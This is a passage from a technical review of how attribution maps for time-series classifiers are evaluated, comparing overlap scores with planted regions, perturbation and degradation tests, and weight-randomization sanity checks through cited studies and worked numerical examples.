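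That is a serious failure for fixed answers, but the new measure may not transfer easily to time series. Rawal and colleagues developed it for tables with separate columns, whereas neighbouring time steps often carry nearly the same information. A step the network ignores can therefore predict its output almost as well as one it uses.

The objection is also weaker when the first four steps of the argument hold. If every accurate classifier must use the whole region and nothing else, one mask is right for all of them. Baer accepts that synthetic evaluation has this weakness but defends it because the researcher controls how the data are generated. This defence is reasonable as long as the researcher uses that control to test the classifier.

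A map can even score well without any model. Suppose the 100-step series has noise of standard deviation 1, steps 41 to 60 are raised by 2, and the series' own values serve as the map. About 14 of the 20 highest values then lie in the region, which gives an IoU of 0.55, compared with 0.11 for random points. Smoothing the series first would raise the IoU further. Faber and colleagues made a similar complaint about graph benchmarks on which marking the nearest nodes could pass for a good explanation. Any paper that plants a visible pattern should report a baseline like this alongside its random one.

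### Testing the classifier before scoring its maps

Distractors make it harder for a model-free map to score well. If we also raise 20 steps elsewhere by 2 in both classes, the 20 highest values are split between the two raised stretches, and the IoU of the raw series falls from 0.55 to about 0.31. A method that still scores high must do more than find large values. Xie and colleagues made their distractors conspicuous for this reason. But a distractor does not show how much of the real pattern the classifier uses, or whether information has leaked into the rest of the background.

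Retraining on the background can detect a leak, but it requires care when regions differ in length. If a program blanks out 30 steps in one class and 60 in the other, the size of the gap reveals the class. Cropping the same number of background steps from every series avoids this.

Generated data also allow a more direct test of the trained classifier. A researcher can make two series from the same noise background, inserting the pulse at steps 41 to 60 in one and the oscillation at the same steps in the other. The two series differ only inside the known region, and each is an ordinary example of its class. If the prediction changes with the pattern in nearly every pair, the region determines the prediction. If the prediction stays the same, it depends on something else. A researcher who standardizes each series separately should swap the patterns after that step, so that the background values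 stay the same.

This test is stronger than reporting accuracy and requires only a few extra predictions. However, it does not establish the fourth step, because the prediction would change in every pair even if the network used only five of the 20 time steps.

### Models with known rules

Kim and colleagues used the same idea in 2022 to verify the reasoning of image classifiers. Each image may contain a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box, which gives 12 combinations. The rule that assigns labels varies by setting. In one, an image belongs to class 1 if it contains the large box, and in another only if it contains both boxes. The researchers trained a network on the images and checked its accuracy on new examples of each combination. Since some combinations differ by a single object, near-perfect accuracy on all of them shows which objects determine the prediction.

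Ten attribution methods were tested under seven rules. Most did reasonably well on average when the rule depended on one object, but none reached an average IoU of 0.5 when it depended on several. These low scores are better evidence against the methods than low scores on ordinary photographs, because a network that relied on the wrong object would have failed the accuracy check.

Two of the earlier difficulties remain. The check shows which object the network uses but not which part of it, so a network that recognises a box by one corner would pass. And under the rule about the large box, an image belongs to class 0 because it has no large box. Kim and colleagues sensibly list no object that the map should highlight in that case, so there is no marked region to compare with the map using IoU.

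Le Nguyen and Ifrim argue in *TSHAP* (2025) that regions assigned by people are not the ground truth of a trained model, so they write a model by hand instead of training one. Each series has 200 steps and is silent except for two stretches of sine wave. The model counts the cycles in each stretch, estimates the two frequencies and adds them. It predicts the positive class if the sum exceeds 60.

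The correct attribution of a time step is then the frequency of its stretch minus 30, or zero in the silence. A stretch with a frequency of 50 supports the positive class, and one with a frequency of 20 counts against it. Le Nguyen and Ifrim count a step as correctly highlighted only if its attribution also has the right sign. Both versions of their method find the waves. The sliding-window version has a recall of 0.975 but a precision of only 0.486, because it spreads attribution into the silence. The version that first looks for whole regions has a precision of 0.952 and a recall of 0.780.

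The rule this model follows is known, which removes the doubts about shortcuts and default classes. However, the model is unlike the networks people want to explain. It counts cycles, which gives a whole number that small changes to the input usually don't affect. Gradients would therefore be zero almost everywhere, and the comparison includes no gradient methods.

Even with the rule written down, the correct attributions depend on the choice of reference. Subtracting 30 compares each stretch with one on the decision boundary. Le Nguyen and Ifrim's method also compares the series with a reference series, and they tried several. They measured agreement by cosine similarity, which is 1 for maps of the same shape and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was 0.911 with a reference on the decision boundary and −0.174 with an all-zero reference.

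The paper concludes that zeros are an unsuitable reference for this task. But in a second task, the model returns the sum of the frequencies, and the correct attributions use a reference value of zero. The same method with the all-zero reference scored 0.922 there. Much of the low score on the first task therefore probably comes from comparing attributions that use one reference with correct attributions that use another.

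A planted mask depends on an unstated choice of which alternative the prediction is compared with. The time steps of a pulse are a natural answer to why the classifier predicted a pulse rather than noise. But the mask also includes steps where a pulse and an oscillation have similar values, and those steps are not evidence for one shape over the other.

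## Comparing overlap with tests that alter the input or the model

An overlap score compares a map with a known region without running the classifier again, whereas a perturbation test runs the classifier on altered series and needs no known region. If both measured faithfulness, they would usually give good scores to the same maps. They often don't, and a map unrelated to the classifier can score well on both.

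### How a perturbation test works

For one series and one map, a common version of the test has five steps:

1. Rank the time steps by attribution.
2. Replace the highest-ranked step with an uninformative value, such as zero or random noise, and record the classifier's probability for the class.
3. Replace the next step in the ranking as well, and continue up to n steps, recording the probability each time.
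4. Return to the original series and do the same from the bottom of the ranking.
5. Compare the two lists of probabilities.

Let Mᵢ be the probability after replacing the i most important steps, and Lᵢ the probability after replacing the i least important ones. The degradation score is the average gap:

DS = (1/n) × Σ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ)

Suppose n is 4. Replacing important steps lowers the probability to 0.80, 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15, while replacing unimportant steps leaves it at 0.95, 0.94, 0.95 and 0.93. The gaps are 0.15, 0.39, 0.65 and 0.78, and the score is their mean, 0.49. A score near 0 means that replacing either set of steps lowers the probability by about the same amount on average, and a negative score means that replacing the supposedly unimportant steps lowers it more.

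Simic, Sabol and Veas (2022) found in *Perturbation Effect* that tests on time series can mislead if they alter only the top-ranked steps. Altering almost any part of a series may reduce the classifier's confidence, so altering the unimportant steps as well serves as a control.

Other versions remove the top k steps all at once (comprehensiveness) or keep only those steps (sufficiency). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* warns that these measures of faithfulness are not equivalent. If any five of the 20 steps in a pattern are enough for the classifier, a map that highlights five of them passes the sufficiency test but fails the comprehensiveness test, because the other 15 steps still support the prediction.

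### Eight tasks scored both ways

Baer and colleagues scored the same maps with chance-corrected AUPRC and with the degradation score. They used eight tasks, with one amplitude task and one length task for each of the four patterns described earlier. The classes differ in the pattern's height (1 or 2) in the amplitude tasks and in its duration (30 or 60 of 150 steps) in the length tasks.

For each task, they trained two convolutional networks, ResNet and InceptionTime, on 1,000 series. They explained 300 test series with plain gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion. For the perturbation test, they used either zeros or Gaussian noise to replace as many time steps as the known region contains.

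The class with the taller or longer pattern had the better AUPRC in seven of the eight tasks, but the other class had the better degradation score in six.

Baer and colleagues also computed Spearman correlations, which are 1 when two measures rank everything in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. They computed a correlation for each series, presumably across the maps from different networks and methods, and then averaged the results. The averages range from −0.18 to 0.291. On the amplitude task with sine waves, the average is −0.18 for the low wave and 0.112 for the tall one. On the sine length task, it is 0.291 for the longer wave and slightly negative for the shorter one.

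The detailed scores for the sine amplitude task show that the conflict depends on the network.

| Network and method | AUPRC: low wave | AUPRC: tall wave | DS with zeros: low wave | DS with zeros: tall wave | DS with noise: low wave | DS with noise: tall wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, integrated gradients | 0.170 | 0.262 | 0.778 | −0.067 | 0.551 | −0.072 |
| ResNet, occlusion | 0.308 | 0.681 | 0.561 | 0.231 | 0.334 | 0.229 |
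| InceptionTime, integrated gradients | 0.256 | 0.645 | 0.537 | 0.415 | 0.383 | 0.412 |
| InceptionTime, occlusion | 0.219 | 0.681 | 0.417 | 0.428 | 0.261 | 0.434 |

With ResNet, the maps overlap the tall wave better but score worse there on the perturbation test. With InceptionTime and noise, the maps score better on the tall wave on both measures. Averaging the results for the two networks hides this difference.

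The ResNet's low degradation scores are evidence against the earlier suggestion that a network might treat the low wave as its default answer. If it did, erasing the tall wave should greatly reduce its confidence and give a high score. The low scores would instead fit a network that tends to classify altered series as tall waves.

Baer, Grau and colleagues had found such class differences on real recordings in an earlier paper, *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025). They proposed subtracting a penalty from the average score. At full strength, the penalty is half the gap between the class scores, so with two classes of equal size the result is the lower of the two scores. For ResNet with integrated gradients and zeros, this reduces a respectable average of 0.36 to −0.07.

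### A study in which the scores agreed

Nguyen, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2023) report in *AMEE* that perturbation scores agree closely with known regions. They compared eight explanation methods on ten synthetic datasets of 50-step series, in which a raised or lowered stretch marks the class. Their perturbation score, explanation power, averages the loss of accuracy over several classifiers and four kinds of replacement values. They rescale it so that the worst map in each comparison scores 0 and the best scores 1.

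On one dataset with autoregressive noise, explanation power and the F1 score against the known region rank the eight methods almost identically, with a Spearman correlation of 0.99. On independent Gaussian noise with a region of the same size, the correlation is only 0.36. There, integrated gradients has a lower F1 score than a random map (0.24 versus 0.36) but higher explanation power (0.53 versus 0).

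The agreement offers limited reassurance, because the classifiers used to test a map may not include the one it explains. If a map marks the evidence for a class, altering the marked steps will reduce the accuracy of any good classifier, whether or not the map describes the model it is meant to explain. The test therefore measures how informative the marked steps are about the class, which is close to what overlap with a planted region measures.

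### What a disagreement can mean

When a map scores high on overlap and low on a perturbation test, or the reverse, the map may be wrong. It may rank the pattern first because the pattern is conspicuous, although the classifier relies on something else. Or the map may be right and the known region wrong for that classifier, because the classifier uses a shortcut or only part of the pattern.

A redundant pattern can make IoU and the test disagree even if both the map and the region are right. In the earlier example, with steps 41 to 60 raised by 1 in one class and lowered by 1 in the other, five steps were enough for 98.7 per cent accuracy. The best possible classifier adds up all 20 steps, so a perfect map has an IoU of 1. But the classifier is still 98.7 per cent accurate after the test has replaced 15 of the 20 steps with zeros. Its confidence falls substantially only at the last few replacements,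 and the degradation score over all 20 is about 0.05.

The replacement values can also distort the test. Suppose steps 41 to 60 form a plateau of height 1 in one class and 2 in the other, and ignore the noise. The classifier averages these steps and predicts "high" with complete confidence if the average is above 1.5, and "low" otherwise. Replacing five steps of a high plateau with zeros lowers the average to 1.5 and flips the prediction, so the degradation score over 20 replacements is 0.80. Zeros only make a low plateau lower, so its prediction never changes and its score is 0, even though both maps are perfect and explain the same classifier.

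(Most of the class differences in the experiments of Baer and colleagues ran in the opposite direction, so this particular mechanism cannot account for them.)

*An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues, 2025) includes a test that takes its replacement values from the average series of an opposing class. In the plateau example, this test would give degradation scores of 0.55 for the high class and 0.50 for the low class. It requires patterns to stay in the same place from one series to the next, because averaging blurs patterns that move into a shallow bump.

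### Two ways to remove a region

Menadjiev and colleagues measured how much the choice of replacement matters by computing their faithfulness score in two ways. The score correlates the credit given to each region with the effect of removing that region. The first version fills the gap with a generated signal, as before, and the second uses a neutral filler that doesn't have to fit its surroundings.

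| Method | Synthetic: generated signal | Synthetic: splice | ECG: generated signal | ECG: splice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAIL | 0.872 | −0.184 | 0.828 | 0.374 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.288 | 0.568 | 0.518 | 0.426 |
| KernelSHAP | −0.227 | 0.491 | 0.662 | 0.478 |
| GroupSegment-SHAP | −0.361 | 0.525 | 0.453 | 0.335 |

On the synthetic series, GRAIL goes from first to last when the filler changes, and integrated gradients goes from a negative correlation to the highest in the table. The series, the classifier and the maps are the same in both columns. Two researchers who each ran a different version would reach opposite conclusions.

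GRAIL computes its credits by generating replacement signals, so the first version tests it on the same operation it uses. Methods that use averages or other fixed fillers have a similar advantage in the second version. Menadjiev and colleagues call this "teaching to the test", so they report both versions. The two versions agree better on ECGs, although GRAIL leads clearly with generated signals but not with the splice.

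The generated signal is also a poor imitation of the original on the synthetic series, where GRAIL's advantage is largest. One measure of the distance between original and regenerated regions is 2.24 on the synthetic series and 0.36 on ECGs. The generator produces smooth curves, which match a heartbeat better than they match independent noise. The synthetic result is therefore weak evidence that GRAIL is more faithful than its competitors.

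In another of their experiments, overlap improved but faithfulness to the model did not. They trained a fast network to predict GRAIL's credits, first with spliced signals and then with generated ones. On synthetic series, switching to generated signals raised the AUPRC of the network's maps against the known regions from 0.415 to 0.452, but their faithfulness under the generated-signal test went from −0.183 to −0.195.

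### Effects that cancel out

Removing several important steps together can hide their effects because, as Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) point out in *TIMING*, some steps support a prediction and others oppose it. Suppose removing one step lowers the probability from 0.6 to 0.3, and removing a second raises it back to 0.6. A test that compares only the first and last probabilities measures no change, so it would give a map that picked these two steps a lower score than a map that picked two weak steps, each lowering the probability by 0.05.

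Their remedy, cumulative prediction difference (CPD), removes the steps one at a time in order of absolute attribution and adds up the size of every change:

CPD = Σ ‖F(xₖ) − F(xₖ₊₁)‖₁

Here xₖ is the series after k removals, F gives the class probabilities, and the bars denote the sum of the absolute changes over all classes. With two classes, the strong pair scores 1.2 and the weak pair 0.2.

On real data, the choice of test can change which explanation looks better. Jang and colleagues explained predictions of patient mortality with integrated gradients, once with signed values and once with absolute values. After they masked the top 10 per cent of points, 85.5 per cent of predictions stayed the same with the signed ranking and 97.4 per cent with the absolute one, which makes the signed ranking look much better. But the absolute ranking scores better on CPD over 50 points, at 0.342 to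 0.248.

CPD's designers acknowledge that an ordering that alternates between supporting and opposing steps inflates the score. CPD also counts any fluctuation that unrealistic inputs cause. Their own method scores highest on CPD, at 0.366, but they designed the measure themselves. An overlap score based on absolute values avoids the cancellation problem because it never adds up changes in the output.

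### Training the classifier on damaged series

Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, tried to remove the distortion by changing how they trained their networks. They replaced random blocks of one to seven steps with Gaussian noise, covering up to 80 per cent of the series. The perturbation test then used the same noise, so the networks had already been trained on series altered this way.

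To compute their main score, they replace time steps in order of importance, starting with the most important, plot the relative fall in confidence against the share of steps replaced, and take the area under the curve. Shapley value sampling, which estimates Shapley values from random orderings of the inputs, did best in most cases. For a transformer on synthetic series it scored 0.943, compared with 0.929 for integrated gradients, 0.407 for random values and 0.362 for KernelSHAP. But for a convolutional network on ECGs it scored 0.341, below DeepLiftSHAP's 0.465.

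Altered data may still be unfamiliar to a network trained on series with random blocks of missing steps, because a map may select steps in a pattern that those blocks never produced. Turbé and colleagues' conclusion that unfamiliar data can no longer explain a fall in confidence is therefore a little too strong. The training also changes the network, which may then rely on more of the series than an ordinary network would. Papadeas and colleagues left this training out because it reduced the accuracy of classifiers other than deep networks.

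Turbé and colleagues also found that attribution values ranked time steps better than they measured each step's share of the prediction. A step with 10 per cent of the attribution did not necessarily account for 10 per cent of the class score. This result favours overlap measures that use only the ranking, such as AUPRC, over relevance mass accuracy.

Perturbation tests can give conflicting results even on one kind of signal. Grad-CAM had the best degradation score in the 2022 comparison on abnormal heartbeats, where the test flattened short windows. *Signal or noise?* applied 12 methods to 90 ECG networks and perturbed up to 30 per cent of the input. Perturbing the points that Grad-CAM highlighted left the networks' AUC-ROC at 0.92, while perturbing those from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, reduced it to about 0.50. The tasks and networks differ, but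 the shape of the maps may also matter, because altering many scattered points makes a signal jagged, and that alone could worsen a network's predictions.

### A map that ignores the model

Using a series' own values as a map gave an IoU of 0.55 in an earlier example. A detector gets a higher IoU by sliding a 20-step window along the 100-step series and highlighting the window with the highest average, again without access to the classifier.

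On the same series, with steps 41 to 60 raised by 2, the detector finds the exact window about five times in six and is usually one step off otherwise. Its average IoU is about 0.98. Few attribution methods would score as well, but the detector's map doesn't explain the classifier, because it would be the same for any classifier, including one that guessed at random.

A perturbation test doesn't necessarily expose the detector. If the classifier uses steps 41 to 60 and those are also the loudest steps, replacing them will hurt the prediction more than replacing the background, so the detector will pass both the overlap test and the perturbation test.

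Distractors remove this coincidence, but they have to be more conspicuous than the pattern. If every series in both classes also has a 20-step stretch raised by 3, the detector almost always selects that stretch and its IoU falls to about 0. If the distractor is only as conspicuous as the pattern, the detector selects between them at random and still averages an IoU of about 0.49.

But a distractor exposes only maps that follow the property it exaggerates. A program that compared the two classes in the training data could learn to ignore the distractor and highlight the real pattern without using any information about the classifier.

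### Randomizing the weights

A more general check changes the model and keeps the series the same. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, all at once or layer by layer, and compares the maps before and after. For a linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient map is (w₁, w₂), so new weights give a new map. The loudness detector gives the same map as before, so it fails the check.

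*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) notes that the output of an edge detector, the image counterpart of the loudness detector, can look like a sensible explanation. Some established methods have a similar fault. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that, under the check, Guided Grad-CAM's maps do not depend on the model's parameters, although the method does well on common measures. Guided Grad-CAM nevertheless had a higher IoU than integrated gradients in the ECG comparison by Suh and colleagues. A related check trains a second network on shuffled labels, which should also change the maps.

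*Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) applies weight randomization to time-series classifiers. It randomizes the layers one after another, from output to input, and measures the structural similarity between the original map and each new one. The sanity score is the negative of the average similarity, so a higher score means the maps changed more.

When the region is known, a researcher can randomize the model's weights and recompute the IoU, which should fall to its chance level. For methods that multiply gradients by the input, however, it may stay well above chance. Suppose the random network's gradients are unrelated to the series, and steps 41 to 60 are again raised by 2. About nine of the 20 largest absolute products still fall in the region, because the input values there are larger. The IoU is then about 0.29, compared with 0.11 for random steps. A paper that reports an IoU of 0.50 for such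 a method should compare it with the randomized network's score, since part of the overlap comes from the input alone.

*Don't Get Me Wrong* cites work by Yona and Greenfeld showing that the check's results depend on the data, so it should not be the only basis for comparing methods. The check is also easy to pass, since even a program that used the weights only to seed a random number generator would do so. GRAIL's fast version learns to imitate the explanations of one particular model, so Menadjiev and colleagues would have to retrain it before applying the check.

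### Comparing two models on the same series

A stricter test uses two accurate classifiers that rely on different regions. Each series contains one pattern at steps 11 to 30 and another at steps 61 to 80, and each pattern comes in two versions. The researcher trains one network on labels that follow the early pattern and the other on labels that follow the late pattern. In each training set, the pattern that doesn't determine the label varies at random. The researcher then swaps the versions of each pattern in turn to confirm which pattern changes each network's prediction.

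Both networks then classify the same test series, and the explanation method produces a map for each network. A map's score is its IoU with the region its own network uses minus its IoU with the region the other network uses. Perfect maps score 1 for both networks. The loudness detector might score 1 for one network, but it would then score −1 for the other. Any method that gives the same map for both networks averages 0, because the two differences cancel.

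Unlike weight randomization, this test requires the map to change in the right direction, so a program that produces random maps would also average about 0. The test doesn't show whether a map covers the steps that each network uses within its region. The explainer should receive only the trained network and the test series. If it had the training labels, it could find the relevant pattern in each training set and score well without using either network.
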